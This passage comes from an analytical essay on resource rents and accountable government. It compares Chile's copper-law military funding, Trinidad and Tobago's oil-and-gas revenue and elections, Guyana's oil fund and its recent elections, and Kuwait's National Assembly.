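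A larger fraud casts doubt on that conclusion. In 2017 prosecutors began uncovering a scheme in which officers of the Carabineros, the national police, had embezzled more than 28 billion pesos over about a decade. The Carabineros received no copper-law money, and the officers stole from the ordinary budget, which Congress approved and taxes mostly funded. Like the army, the police had a closed hierarchy and weak outside supervision, which may have mattered more than where the money came from.

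The armed forces also differed from civilian ministries in ways unrelated to copper. All countries keep some details of weapons purchases secret. Military commanders also controlled troops and had legal protections that a minister of education lacked. Pinochet's constitution made it hard for an elected president to dismiss them until a reform in 2005, and another law set a minimum for the forces' ordinary budget.

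A better comparison is between the copper-law money and Codelco's other payments to the state, since both came from the same mines. Álvarez Cárcamo reports that Codelco expected a surplus of more than $9 billion for 2006, about 6% of GDP, after deducting what it owed the military. The part that went to the Treasury entered the public accounts, where Congress could debate its use, while the military's 10% went into secret accounts. Both were rent, so the different treatment must have come from the spending rules.

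The guaranteed minimum supports this reading. When copper prices were low, the Treasury had to top up the weapons money from its general revenue, most of which came from taxes. The annual budget had to include a line for these top-ups, and spending could exceed the amount stated there, so taxes as well as copper revenue could fund secret purchases. The armed forces did not have to ask Congress for the money because the law guaranteed it.

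### Repeal in 2019 and the new defense fund

Elected presidents were slow to remove the guarantee. Ricardo Lagos, elected in 2000, promised only to review part of the law. Michelle Bachelet, who took office in 2006, promised to repeal it, but it outlasted both of her terms. Álvarez Cárcamo argued that annual budgets would expose defense to political bargaining. He also cited an economist's point that repeal would send the money to the Treasury, which has to pay for defense anyway. That is true of the total sum, but Congress could then spend some of it on something else.

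Congress passed Law 21,174 in September 2019, under President Sebastián Piñera, ending the military's claim on copper sales. Codelco continues to pay 10% of its export sales through 2028, but the money now goes to the Treasury for general use. The rate then falls by 2.5 percentage points a year until it reaches zero in 2032, which spares the government a large, sudden loss of revenue.

To finance weapons, the law created a multi-year fund tied to a four-year investment program, and a separate reserve for emergencies. Both were to start with balances left over from the old system. *Minuta Presupuesto 2024 Ministerio de Defensa* (2023), from the free-market Santiago research institute Libertad y Desarrollo, reproduces an article of the 2024 budget that suspended the transfer of those balances for a year. Carrasco Astudillo, in *La paralización del mecanismo de financiamiento de las capacidades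 estratégicas*, argues that such budget laws kept the main fund from being established until at least 2024, and the emergency reserve from being established in 2025.

Military planners would consider this a failure, since the forces need to know years ahead what they can afford. It also shows that elected politicians gained real control of the money. Under the old law, a finance minister who needed savings could not simply have postponed the weapons payments in the annual budget.

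The main fund now receives regular funding. The *Ley de Presupuestos año 2025*, from Chile's budget office (DIPRES), gives it $488.4 million, and DIPRES's *Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos año 2026* proposed $490.3 million, 0.4% more. Libertad y Desarrollo (2025) describes 2026 as the fund's second year of funding. Both amounts are less than half of what the copper levy raised at its peak, and the funding no longer rises automatically with the copper price.

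Congress still has limited control over this spending. DIPRES's *Información complementaria de gastos establecidos por leyes permanentes* lists $488.4 million of the 2026 total as spending required by Law 21,174, and Chile's constitution bars Congress from cutting such spending when it votes on the annual budget. The fund's accounts are public, and a government can propose suspending payments, as happened for 2024. But members of Congress who wanted to spend the money on hospitals instead would first have to change the law.

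## Trinidad and Tobago's elected governments on oil and gas

Trinidad and Tobago, a Caribbean country of about 1.4 million people, has at times drawn more than half its government revenue from oil and gas, but voters have repeatedly changed the government. All adults have had the vote since 1946, when the islands were a British colony. The country became independent in 1962. As in Britain, the prime minister needs the support of a majority in the elected house of parliament.

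Trinidad and Tobago's democracy developed in an economy that already depended largely on oil exports, whereas Norway had been a full democracy for decades before it found oil. *Trinidad and Tobago Selected Issues*, an IMF study by Chaverri Morales, Nagle and Matz (2026), dates commercial oil production to 1908, and by the middle of the century petroleum earned most of the colony's export revenue.

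### Energy's share of revenue, GDP and jobs

Energy supplied roughly a fifth of government revenue in the early 1970s and about three fifths around 1980. The share fell to a quarter or less in the late 1990s, and a natural gas boom lifted it above half by 2008. Energy's share of GDP rose from around a fifth to two fifths in the first boom, fell to about a quarter, and passed two fifths in 2008. The industry employed only a few percent of workers even during the booms.

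The table uses data from the Trinidad and Tobago Ministry of Finance's *Central Government Fiscal Operations*. The fiscal year starts in October, and one US dollar buys about 6.8 Trinidad and Tobago dollars.

| Fiscal year | Energy revenue, TT$ billion | All other revenue, TT$ billion | Energy share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 7.9 | 26.5 | 23 |
| 2020/21 | 9.5 | 27.8 | 25 |
| 2021/22 | 30.4 | 24.2 | 56 |
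| 2022/23 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 52 |
| 2023/24 | 14.0 | 33.8 | 29 |
| 2024/25 | 17.2 | 33.4 | 34 |

Energy's share more than doubled in a year when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices, but had almost halved two years later. Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago's *Economic DataPack June 2026* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 32% for 2024/25, and 28% for the seven months to April 2026, down from 35% a year earlier. The energy sector made up nearly a fifth of GDP in 2025, but petroleum and gas accounted for only 10,200 of the country's 569,900 jobs that December.

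Trinidad and Tobago saves much less of its oil and gas revenue than Norway does. Its Heritage and Stabilisation Fund, which dates from 2007, receives money only when energy revenue exceeds the budget forecast by more than 10%, so a government that correctly forecasts a boom can spend all the revenue from it. The fund held about 24% of GDP in 2025. Chaverri Morales and colleagues find a correlation of 0.98 between government spending and the oil price from 1990 to 2008. After 2008, spending did not fall when revenue did, and central government debt rose from 27% of GDP in 2005 to about 68% at the end of 2025. Governments could therefore put off raising taxes on residents.

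### Did governments lose when rents fell?

The People's National Movement (PNM), led by the historian Eric Williams, took office in 1956 and governed for 30 years. Its worst crisis came when oil revenue was modest. In early 1970 thousands of people in the Black Power movement marched against unemployment, racial discrimination and foreign ownership of the economy. Williams declared a state of emergency in April, and part of the small army mutinied the same day. The coast guard kept the mutineers from reaching the capital by shelling the road out of their barracks. Opposition parties boycotted the 1971 election, and the PNM won every seat on a turnout of about a third.

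Williams announced in September 1973 that he would retire, but changed his mind that December as the oil price soared. His government used the boom to buy out foreign companies, subsidize fuel and food, and create public jobs. The PNM won comfortably in 1976, and again in 1981, after his death. The country had a free press and independent courts throughout, but the state sued over bribes paid to John O'Halloran, a former minister close to Williams, only after the PNM had lost power.

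The oil price halved in 1986. That December a coalition, the National Alliance for Reconstruction, won 33 of 36 seats, and the PNM handed over power peacefully. The new government cut public servants' pay, borrowed from the IMF and introduced a 15% value-added tax in January 1990. That July about a hundred members of an armed Muslim group, Jamaat al Muslimeen, stormed parliament and held Prime Minister A.N.R. Robinson and others hostage. Around two dozen people died before the group surrendered six days later. Austerity had made the government unpopular, but the group also had its own dispute with the state over land. Robinson's party kept only two seats in the 1991 election.

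Both uprisings came when rents were low, which fits the looser claim that oil stabilizes whatever kind of government a country has. Neither fits Dunning's model of coups backed by the rich, because junior officers led the mutiny and the attackers of 1990 had little support from the rich.

Since 1991 the PNM, which most voters of African descent support, and the United National Congress (UNC), which most voters of Indian descent support, have traded power. The table sorts all 15 general elections since independence by whether the average world oil price in the election year was lower than three years earlier.

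| Oil price | Incumbents kept office | Incumbents lost office |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than three years before | 2020 | 1986, 1995, 2015, 2025 |
| Not lower | 1966, 1971, 1976, 1981, 2000, 2002, 2007 | 1991, 2001, 2010 |

Incumbents lost four of the five elections that followed a fall in the price, and three of the other ten. This is consistent with rents helping governments stay in power, but the evidence is thin. If the seven losses were distributed at random among the fifteen elections, at least four would be in those five about one time in ten. The gap also shrinks when prices are compared with those two years before the election instead of three. By that measure, incumbents lost four of the six elections that followed a fall and three of the other nine.

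Some governments also lost office for reasons that had little to do with energy. In 1995 the two main parties tied, and the UNC took office with the support of two members from Tobago. They tied again in 2001, after a split in the UNC, and the president chose the PNM's leader as prime minister. By 2025 the PNM had governed for almost ten years, and violent crime was a major issue. The UNC won 26 of 41 seats that April.

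The 2010 election matters most for the argument that taxing work keeps governments accountable. Oil and gas prices had dropped from their 2008 peak, but energy still supplied about half of government revenue. Voters reduced the governing PNM to 12 of 41 seats, and Prime Minister Patrick Manning left office within days. Botswana's voters never removed a government in the years when minerals supplied half or more of its revenue.

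### What residents paid in the booms

Trinidad and Tobago's government kept taxing residents through both booms, whereas Chile had abolished its direct taxes in the nitrate years. The second boom did lead the government to lower taxes. In 2006 it replaced a two-rate income tax with a single rate of 25%, raised the amount people could earn tax-free to TT$60,000 a year, and cut the main company tax rate from 30% to 25%.

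The first TT$90,000 of income, or about US$13,300, has been tax-free since 2023. Ignoring other deductions, someone who earns TT$120,000 owes 25% of the remaining TT$30,000, which is TT$7,500 or 6.25% of their income. Governments also raised the tax-free amount in 2016 and 2021, when energy revenue was low, so booms don't explain every tax cut.

In most years, taxes outside the energy sector still bring in more revenue than energy does. According to the Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago, non-energy income taxes supplied 29% of revenue in 2024/25, and taxes on goods and services supplied 21%. Non-energy revenue fell by TT$3.6 billion in 2021/22, while energy revenue tripled. Value-added tax refunds may explain some of the fall, because they reduce net revenue.

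Governments have also been slow to pay such refunds. In the budget speech published as the Trinidad Guardian's *Budget 2027* (2026), Finance Minister Davendranath Tancoo said the PNM had left TT$10.6 billion in unpaid tax refunds. A government that holds back refunds is borrowing from taxpayers without their consent, and businesses evidently lacked the leverage to stop it.

### The property tax dispute

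The most open conflict over taxation has been about property tax, which raises very little. Many property owners had long paid a land and building tax based on decades-old valuations. In 2009 the PNM passed the Property Tax Act, which charged homes 3% of their estimated annual rental value. The UNC and its allies campaigned in 2010 on the slogan "axe the tax", won the election, and waived the tax without repealing the act.

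In 2011 the new government tried to restore the earlier tax and its old assessment roll through a bill, *The Lands and Buildings Taxes Act*, but the bill never replaced the 2009 act. Caribbean Times' *TRINIDAD-Opposition votes against property tax legislation* reports that Keith Rowley, the PNM prime minister from 2015, later accused the UNC of hypocrisy for opposing the tax, pointing out that the government it led had itself let the waiver end in December 2015.

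The PNM took more than eight years to send out property tax bills. A court challenge by a former UNC minister halted the collection of valuation forms in 2017, and parliament amended the law the next year. Finance minister Imbert (2024) told parliament in *Statement on the Implementation of Property Tax* that homeowners had begun to receive tax assessments that February.

Many owners objected at once. Newsday's *Imbert* (2024) describes the owner of a substantial property who insisted on paying the old bill of about TT$230 a year, which implied a rent of TT$700 a month. The government responded within weeks by cutting the residential rate from 3% to 2% and allowing more time to review valuations, according to PwC's *Trinidad and Tobago Property Tax Update* (2024). After a standard 10% deduction, the bill for a house that could rent for TT$3,000 a month fell from TT$972 a year to TT$648.

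The concession did not satisfy the opposition leader, Kamla Persad-Bissessar of the UNC, who called the property tax a "poverty" tax and demanded total repeal (Stabroek News, *Trinidad opposition Leader*, 2024). Samaroo reported in the Trinidad Guardian that property owners had paid TT$105 million by November 2024. After winning the April 2025 election, Persad-Bissessar called repeal a matter of principle but ruled out refunds (Haynes, *No refunds for property tax; TTRA scrapped, BIR to stay*, 2025).

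Section 17 of the Parliament of Trinidad and Tobago's *Finance Act, 2025* (2025) repealed the Property Tax Act in December 2025. The same law introduced a surcharge on landlords from January 2026, set at 2.5% or 3.5% of the rent they actually receive, so people who live in their own homes pay nothing. Tancoo contrasted it with the PNM's tax on "fictional rent", according to Caribbean National Weekly. The government also gave landlords more time to register after public engagement, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Ministry of Finance's *Landlord Business Surcharge Registration Deadline Extended to June 30th, 2026*.

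Property owners clearly had leverage in this dispute, and they used courts, protest and votes to lower a tax and then remove it. But this was not tax bargaining in the full sense, because the owners avoided the tax and gained no new control over spending. The government could afford to give way because the TT$105 million was less than 1% of energy revenue in 2024/25, and a small drop in the gas price could have cost the budget more. Homeowners also resist property taxes where the state has no such income, as California's voters did in 1978, so energy money explains the government's response better than it explains the protest.

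The government gave up a tax on most homeowners when it needed money. Chaverri Morales and colleagues estimate that, to keep spending permanently within what its resource wealth can support, the state would have to raise taxes or cut spending by 10.6% of non-energy GDP in 2026. The government instead chose several taxes that fewer people pay directly. The Finance Act put a 0.25% levy on the assets of banks and insurers and a surcharge on electricity used by businesses. The October 2026 budget added taxes on foreign digital services and heavy users of electricity while raising welfare grants, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *Govt's $63.3B budget gives more to pensioners, taxes remote digital services* (2026).

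Workers also have to pay more. PwC's *Finance Act 2025* (2026) lists an increase in national insurance contributions to 16.2% of earnings in January 2026 and 19.2% a year later, with employers paying two thirds. Someone who earns TT$13,600 a month or more pays TT$169.50 a week in 2026 and will pay TT$200.80 a week in 2027. These contributions fund pensions and other benefits, so the increase is easier to defend than a tax with no visible return, which is consistent with Ross's finding that people weigh taxes against services.

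A related dispute over who should collect taxes came closer to a bargain about government itself. The PNM had created a revenue authority to replace the existing tax and customs offices. Persad-Bissessar objected that a minister would choose its members and could use people's tax returns against them. Colm Imbert, by then in opposition, called the authority the only realistic way to improve collection, according to the Trinidad Guardian. Parliament abolished it in 2025 and required the existing tax board to keep minutes, its members to declare conflicts of interest, and its annual report to go to parliament. These new rules make tax collectors more accountable but don't control how ministers spend the money.

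### Other explanations for a lasting democracy

Inherited institutions explain much of why Trinidad and Tobago stayed democratic. Jamaica and Barbados also kept parliamentary government after British rule, and their voters changed governments regularly with little oil wealth. Trinidad and Tobago may therefore have stayed democratic for reasons that had little to do with how it raised revenue. But inherited institutions were not enough on their own, since Guyana had the same ones and a similar party system, yet held rigged elections for about two decades.

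The even balance between the parties has probably helped keep governments accountable. People of Indian and African descent each make up a little over a third of the population, so neither party can count on permanent power, and each has reason to want courts and auditors that will restrain the other. This argument fits the years after 1986 better than the earlier period, when the PNM won five elections in a row between 1961 and 1981 against a divided opposition.

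A few thousand oil workers could stop the production that funded the state, which gave them leverage that taxpayers lacked. Their strike in 1937 spread across the colony and added to the pressure on Britain to let more people vote. After independence their union was among the government's strongest critics, although a 1965 law restricted strikes and police broke up a march by oil and sugar workers in 1975. The union lost much of its power when the main refinery closed in 2018. Voters still removed a government in 2025, so democracy no longer depends on the union, even if the union helped sustain it earlier.

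The remaining explanation is that the non-energy economy never disappeared. Chaverri Morales and colleagues find that manufacturing kept its share of the economy through the gas boom of the 2000s, although a resource boom normally shrinks it. But much of this industry depended on gas and electricity that the state kept below market prices. Energy-intensive products such as steel and cement rose from 10% of non-energy goods exports in the early 1970s to 61% in 2010–2015, while textiles almost vanished. Factory owners and workers who seem independent of the energy sector in the tax accounts therefore relied on rents that never passed through the budget, and the state is also a large employer. The government still needed their taxes, since revenue from outside the energy sector made up 44% of the total even in 2021/22.

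Trinidad and Tobago has at times relied on resource money about twice as heavily as Norway does now. Energy supplied around half of government revenue or more for most of the decade after 1973 and again for several years before 2010, and elections, courts and an opposition press survived both periods. In 2010 the incumbents lost an election and left office at about that level of dependence. The country never depended almost entirely on resource money, so its record cannot show whether voters could remove a government that needed almost no taxes from them.

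## Guyana's oil boom and its elections

Guyana, on the north coast of South America, has just under a million people. Like Trinidad and Tobago, it inherited a parliament and courts from British rule. ExxonMobil began pumping oil off its coast on December 20, 2019. Oil and gas made up 2% of GDP that year and 37% the next.

The table shows the change. Most of the figures come from finance minister Ashni Singh's budget speech, *Budget 2026* (Singh 2026), and the revenue, spending and export shares for 2022 and 2023 come from the IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). The export shares for 2020 and 2021 are rough. The fund is the Natural Resource Fund, which receives all of the state's oil income.

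| Year | Oil, % of GDP | Crude oil, % of goods exports | Paid into fund, US$ billion | Taken out, US$ billion | Fund money, % of state revenue | Fund money, % of state spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 37 | about 40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 45 | about 70 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 62 | 87 | 1.25 | 0.61 | 29 | 21 |
| 2023 | 68 | 88 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 35 | 26 |
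| 2024 | 75 | 91 | 2.57 | 1.59 | 42 | 28 |
| 2025 | 76 | 88 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 52 | 39 |
| 2026 | 77 | 88 | 5.14 (to October) | 2.37 | 46 | 33 |

The figures for 2026 are budget forecasts from January, except for the deposits. The GDP column uses prices from 2012, when oil was expensive, so it somewhat overstates oil's share. At current prices, oil was 57% of GDP in 2022 and 65% in 2024, according to the IMF. Both measures count the industry's whole output, and rent is only part of that output.

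Oil overtook the rest of the economy, but non-oil GDP still grew by 58% after inflation between 2019 and 2025. Much of that growth depended on oil money. Construction more than tripled, and the government's capital spending in 2025 was one and a half times what it collected from the non-oil economy. A road builder may pay ordinary company tax and still earn most of his income from the oil fund.

### Why the state's share was small until 2026

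Oil supplied three quarters of Guyana's output in 2025 but only about half of state revenue, because the contract let the companies recover their costs first. ExxonMobil works with Chevron and the Chinese company CNOOC in the Stabroek Block, the source of all the oil so far. Out of every $100 of oil sold, the companies could keep up to $75 to cover their costs. They split the remaining $25, called profit oil, equally with the government and also paid it a $2 royalty, so the state received $14.50.

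The accounts fit this formula. In 2025 Guyana exported US$17.8 billion of crude, and the state received US$2.47 billion, or 14%. For the first half of 2026, Martinez (2026), in *Guyana Banked $2bn of Oil Money in Six Months*, values the oil at US$12 billion, which puts the state's share at 17%. Kaieteur News' *US$15B in oil exported in first six months* (2026) values it at US$15 billion, which puts the share at 13%.

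The state gets much more once the companies have recovered their past spending. If their costs take only $20 of every $100, profit oil rises to $80 and the government's half rises to $40. President Irfaan Ali said in August 2026 that this had happened and that the government's share of the oil had risen from 12.5% to 39.8%. The natural resources minister, Vickram Bharrat, said the change came in July, and in November he said the share was still 40%.

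Critics reply that the fund's own reports don't match the minister's 40% profit oil claim. A letter to the editor of Kaieteur News, *Minister of Natural Resource 40% Profit Oil Claim doesn't match* (2026), starts from the US$228 million in royalties the fund received in October. If that was 2% of sales from July to September, sales were US$11.4 billion. Profit oil payments in those months were US$1.78 billion, or 15.6% of sales. Adding all of October's payments raises the share only to 24.6%.

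But the letter's estimate of sales looks too high. Guyana was producing about 900,000 barrels a day, or 83 million barrels in three months, so sales of US$11.4 billion would require an average price near $138 a barrel. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was at about $89 on October 20. The royalty payment may have covered more than one quarter. At $90 a barrel, sales would have been about US$7.5 billion, and the state's share would have been 24% without October's payments and 38% with them. The higher figure favors the government because it compares four months of payments with three months of oil. The published receipts therefore show a large increase but do not establish that the share reached 40%.

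Oil revenue has clearly increased. Guyana's oil fund received US$778 million in August, according to Kaieteur News' *Guyana earned US$778M from oil in August* (2026), and The Rio Times' *Guyana Oil Fund Takes Record US$1.26B Month* (2026) reports that it received more in October than in any previous month. By the end of September, the state had already received US$3.88 billion, more than the US$2.74 billion budgeted for the whole year, according to The Rio Times' *Guyana Oil Earnings Reach US$3.88 Billion* (2026).

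The government also disputes some of the costs ExxonMobil has claimed. The state loses $50 for every $100 of improper costs, so auditors matter as much to Guyana's revenue as tax inspectors do elsewhere. In 2026 the IMF urged the government to settle these audits, through arbitration if necessary (Jamaica Gleaner, *IMF urges Guyana to resolve Exxon cost-oil disputes, strengthen oversight*, 2026).

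### Withdrawals, tax cuts and cash grants

Guyana spends most of its oil income within a year or so of receiving it. Each year, the government can withdraw up to all of the first US$1 billion deposited the previous year, 95% of the second, 90% of the third, 85% of the fourth, 50% of the fifth and 10% of anything above that. The 2026 limit of US$2.37 billion was 96% of what the fund had received in 2025, according to OilNOW's *Guyana gov’t can withdraw US$2.37 billion from oil fund*. Norway withdraws about 3% of its fund's total value each year.

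The formula that parliament passed in 2021 was stricter. It let the government withdraw all of the first US$500 million but a shrinking share of each further US$500 million, and would have permitted about US$1.3 billion in 2025. A change in 2024 raised the limit for 2025, an election year, to almost US$2.5 billion.

The government has also borrowed, and public debt rose from about US$1.8 billion in 2019 to more than US$7.7 billion in 2026, according to *Guyana's Debt Has Ballooned Since First Oil, Raising Resource-Curse Fears* (Williams, 2026). Because the economy grew even faster, debt fell as a share of GDP, from 47% in 2020 to 29% in 2025.

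Some of the money has gone to lower taxes and direct payments. The main changes since the present government took office in August 2020 are these (US$1 buys about 208 Guyana dollars, or GY$):

- **Schoolchildren:** The government restored a yearly cash grant and raised it in stages to GY$60,000 per child in 2026, plus GY$25,000 for uniforms and transport.
- **Fuel:** It cut the excise tax on fuel to zero in March 2022, at a cost of around GY$100 billion a year.
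- **Adults:** It began paying every adult a one-time GY$100,000 in late 2024. Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reports another grant for everyone, worth US$500, in 2026.
- **Wages:** By 2025 it had doubled the amount people could earn tax-free, from GY$65,000 to GY$130,000 a month, and cut the main income tax rate from 28% to 25%. A further increase in 2026 freed another 5,000 people from income tax.
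- **Property and business:** In 2026 it ended the net property tax on individuals, according to Colibri Advisory, and company tax on farming and food processing.

These changes greatly reduced an ordinary worker's income tax. Ignoring other deductions, someone earning GY$150,000 a month owed GY$23,800 under the 2020 rules, or 16% of their pay, and GY$5,000 under the 2025 rules, or 3%. The IMF would prefer cash transfers targeted at the poor, but a payment to every adult is quick to deliver and easy for voters to remember.

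Guyana still taxes its people. Non-oil taxes came to about 22% of non-oil GDP in both 2022 and 2025, because companies and shoppers paid more as wage earners paid less. Personal income tax and withholding tax together fell from 20% of state revenue in 2024 to 12% in 2025, and foreign contractors pay some of these taxes. The government therefore still needs tax revenue, but it depends much less on taxing work than it did before oil.

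### The count that lasted five months

Guyana's worst recent electoral crisis came before the government had spent any oil money. In December 2018 President David Granger's coalition lost a vote of no confidence, which should have led to an election within three months. The coalition challenged the no-confidence vote in court, and the election did not take place until March 2, 2020, ten weeks after oil production began.

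The dispute centered on Region Four, which includes the capital, Georgetown, and more than two fifths of the voters. The official in charge there announced totals that would have given Granger a second term but did not match the tally sheets from the polling stations. Observers from the Organization of American States, the European Union and the Commonwealth objected. The chief justice ruled that the official had broken the law, but two days later the official announced much the same result.

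The Caribbean Community then helped arrange a recount of every vote and sent a team to observe it. The recount ended in June and put the opposition People's Progressive Party/Civic (PPP/C) ahead by 15,416 votes. The chief election officer still tried to exclude about 115,000 votes, enough to reverse the result. On July 8 the Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's final court of appeal, rejected the legal basis for excluding them. A week later the United States announced visa restrictions on Guyanese officials it considered responsible for undermining the election. The election commission declared Ali the winner on August 2, and Granger left office.

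As Moore and Dunning would expect, oil may have made the coalition more reluctant to leave, since the next government would control billions of dollars. But Granger's party had rigged elections from 1968 to 1985, when Guyana had no oil, so it hardly needed oil money as a reason to try again in 2020.

The incumbents gave way after judges, regional observers and foreign governments left them no lawful or diplomatically tolerable way to stay in office. Taxpayers' leverage did little to settle the dispute. Foreign pressure can evidently help keep a small state's government accountable, however it funds its budget. Oil may weaken that pressure by making Guyana less dependent on aid, but the country still needs foreign support against Venezuela, which claims about two thirds of Guyana's territory.

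### The 2025 election and Azruddin Mohamed

The September 1, 2025 election was the first national vote since oil money began reaching the budget. The PPP/C won 36 of 65 seats, three more than in 2020, with about 55% of the vote. Observers found the voting and counting orderly but criticized the governing party's use of public resources and its advantage in state media. The result is consistent with the idea that rents help incumbents, though a government presiding over such rapid growth would have been hard to beat in any country.

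We Invest in Nationhood, a party only a few months old, came second with 16 seats and about a quarter of the vote, pushing the alliance around Granger's old party into third place with 12 seats. The new party's leader, Azruddin Mohamed, comes from a wealthy gold-trading family. The US Treasury had sanctioned him and his father in June 2024, alleging that they evaded taxes on gold exports and bribed officials.

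Mohamed's legal troubles grew with his political importance. Guyanese authorities charged him in 2025 with evading tax on an imported luxury car. A month after the election, US prosecutors in Florida indicted him and his father for fraud and money laundering connected with gold. Guyanese police arrested both men on October 31 at the US government's request, and a court released them on bail while it considered extradition. Both deny wrongdoing. Opposition members of parliament could not formally elect Mohamed as their leader until January 2026 because the speaker, from the governing side, was slow to call the meeting.

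The case is hard to classify. The US allegations predate the party, and a court that can try a rich politician for tax evasion is part of accountable government. But the Guyanese government would benefit from removing its main opponent, and a minister has a say in the final decision on extradition. Whether Mohamed's party can keep operating, and choose another leader if it loses him, will be better evidence about Guyana's democracy than the charges are.

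His rise also supports the argument about independent livelihoods. Gold exports earned US$1.6 billion in 2025 and the industry directly employed more than 20,000 people, so Guyana has wealth outside the oil fund that can pay for an opposition party. But gold complicates the argument because it also produces rents, and anyone who makes a fortune from it needs licenses and customs clearance from the state.

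### Who controls the oil fund

Both main parties have written laws for the fund, which differ in who oversees it. Granger's coalition passed the first in 2019, with a 22-member oversight committee that included lawyers, journalists, trade unionists and representatives of the regions. The PPP/C replaced it in December 2021 with a law that created a nine-member committee. During that session, opposition members tried to carry off the speaker's mace. Kaieteur News' *Tighter guard on oil fund needed as Guyana’s profits grow* (2026) reports that Aubrey Norton, who leads Granger's old party, wants a panel of experts as well. Norton also dismissed parliament's oversight as a formality, because the majority hears objections and then does what it had planned.

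Citizens can still see how much money enters and leaves the fund. The central bank publishes monthly reports, and the minister must notify parliament of each payment. NCN Guyana, the state broadcaster, reported that the speaker circulated the oversight committee's annual report in 2026. The letter disputing the 40% share drew on these disclosures. Nobody could have done the same with Chile's copper accounts, which were secret.

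Oil money is harder to follow after it leaves the fund. The law reserves it for national development priorities and disaster relief, but it goes into the same account as taxes, and Kaieteur News' *Guyana earned US$2.5B from oil in 2025, withdrew $2.4B* (2026) notes that the government has not named the projects it pays for. Vice President Bharrat Jagdeo says nobody can match each oil dollar to a project once the money is in the general budget. He is right about the accounting, and Norway's fund transfers work the same way. Parliament's scrutiny of the whole budget is the useful check, but a government with a seven-seat majority has little to fear from it.

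International ratings of Guyana's democracy and corruption have changed little since 2019. Freedom House, a US organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave Guyana 74 out of 100 for 2019, 73 for 2020 and similar scores through 2024. On the Economist Intelligence Unit's ten-point Democracy Index, Guyana scored 6.15 in 2019, 6.01 in 2020 and 6.11 in 2024. Its score on Transparency International's corruption index was 40 out of 100 in 2019 and 39 in 2024. The clearest decline was in press freedom, where Reporters Without Borders moved Guyana from 60th in the world in 2023 to 77th in 2024. In all of these years, the state received about a seventh of the value of its oil.

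### How dependent the budget could become

Deposits made in 2026 will reach the budget in 2027. The fund had received US$5.14 billion by October, which already allows the government to withdraw about US$4.2 billion in 2027, compared with the US$2.6 billion it forecast in January. If other revenue grows by a tenth, the fund will supply around 60% of total revenue, a larger share than energy supplied in Trinidad and Tobago in 2021/22.

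The formula makes it hard for the fund's share of revenue to rise much further. The government can withdraw only a tenth of any deposits above US$5 billion. The threshold for a near-total rent state is three quarters of revenue. To supply that much in 2027, the fund would have needed deposits of more than US$40 billion in 2026, over twice the value of Guyana's oil exports in 2025. The government could reach the threshold more easily by roughly halving its other revenue, or by changing the formula again, which takes only an ordinary majority in parliament.

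Guyana's first seven years of oil show that a country may have little time to prepare. They also show that elections, courts and opposition parties that predate the oil can survive a rapid increase in rents, at least at first. But voters last removed a government in 2020, two years before oil money entered the budget, so nobody knows whether a party that has grown used to spending it would leave office after losing an election. The next national election is due by 2030. In January the government forecast withdrawals of US$4.3 billion in 2029, seven times the 2022 amount.

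## Kuwait's parliament in an oil-funded state

Kuwait has been a near-total rent state for most of its independence, but for much of that time it also had an elected parliament that its rulers could not ignore. The National Assembly first met in 1963. The ruling Al-Sabah family shut it down from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and the emir, Kuwait's hereditary ruler, shut it down again in May 2024. Apart from short breaks before elections, it operated for about 50 of its first 61 years.

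Kuwait fails the test for a precedent because voters could not replace the emir or the prime minister he chose.

### Citizens on state salaries

In fiscal year 2024/25, oil and gas accounted for 43.9% of GDP and 87.8% of government revenue, according to Oxford Business Group. The table uses finance ministry figures from Kuwait News' *المالية* (2026) ("Finance Ministry"). The 2024/25 amounts, except the deficit, are calculated from the percentage changes that source reports. One dinar is worth about $3.20.

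| Billion dinars | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil revenue | 19.4 | 13.6 |
| Other revenue | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Spending | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| Deficit | 1.05 | 7.14 |
| Oil, % of revenue | 88 | 83 |

The budget leaves out income from Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, so the state depends more on outside income than these figures suggest. Kuwait has no personal income tax and no value-added tax. In February 2026 the IMF (2026) urged Kuwait to introduce a 5% value-added tax and extend its 15% company tax to all domestic companies.

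About four fifths of employed Kuwaitis work for the state, while foreigners hold more than nine tenths of private-sector jobs. *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* (Herb 2017) explains how oil wealth produces this division. The government can afford to hire most citizens who finish school or college, at wages that give them a rich country's standard of living. Private companies hire cheaper workers from abroad. The state rarely makes these workers citizens, because each new citizen would have a claim on the oil money. About 1.5 million of Kuwait's roughly 5 million residents are citizens, so oil revenue in 2025/26 came to about $9,000 per resident but $29,000 per citizen.

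Kuwait has come as close as any country with an assertive parliament to having an economy that hardly needs its citizens' labor. If most Kuwaitis stopped working, private companies would keep nearly all their staff and the treasury would lose no income tax. Kuwaitis' salaries are largely a way of sharing out the oil money. In 2025/26 the state spent about 15 billion dinars on pay, more than its oil revenue.

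Kuwait's economy needs a lot of labor, but most of the workers cannot vote. But citizens run the ministries, courts and police and hold most jobs in the state oil companies, so the government would struggle to function without them.

### What the assembly could do

Voters elected 50 members of Kuwait's National Assembly. Only men could vote until 2005, when the assembly extended the vote to women. Members could summon a minister for public questioning, and a majority of the elected members could then vote to remove him. Herb (2016), in *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly*, considers this power the main reason the assembly was stronger than any other in the Gulf monarchies. No such vote had passed when Herb wrote, but several ministers had resigned because they expected to lose.

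The emir always appointed the prime minister from his own family, and the assembly had no say in the choice. It could only declare that it was unable to work with him, and the emir then had to either dismiss him or call an election. Political pressure was sometimes more effective than this rule. In November 2011 Prime Minister Nasser al-Mohammed al-Sabah resigned after members demanded to question him about alleged payments to other members and after protesters broke into the assembly building.

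The constitution required a law for any public loan, general tax or oil concession, so all of these needed the assembly's approval. The government had an advantage because unelected ministers could also vote on laws. With 15 unelected ministers, the full house had 65 votes. The government needed only 18 of the 50 elected members to pass a law, while its opponents needed 33 to defeat it.

Even so, the assembly changed several large decisions:

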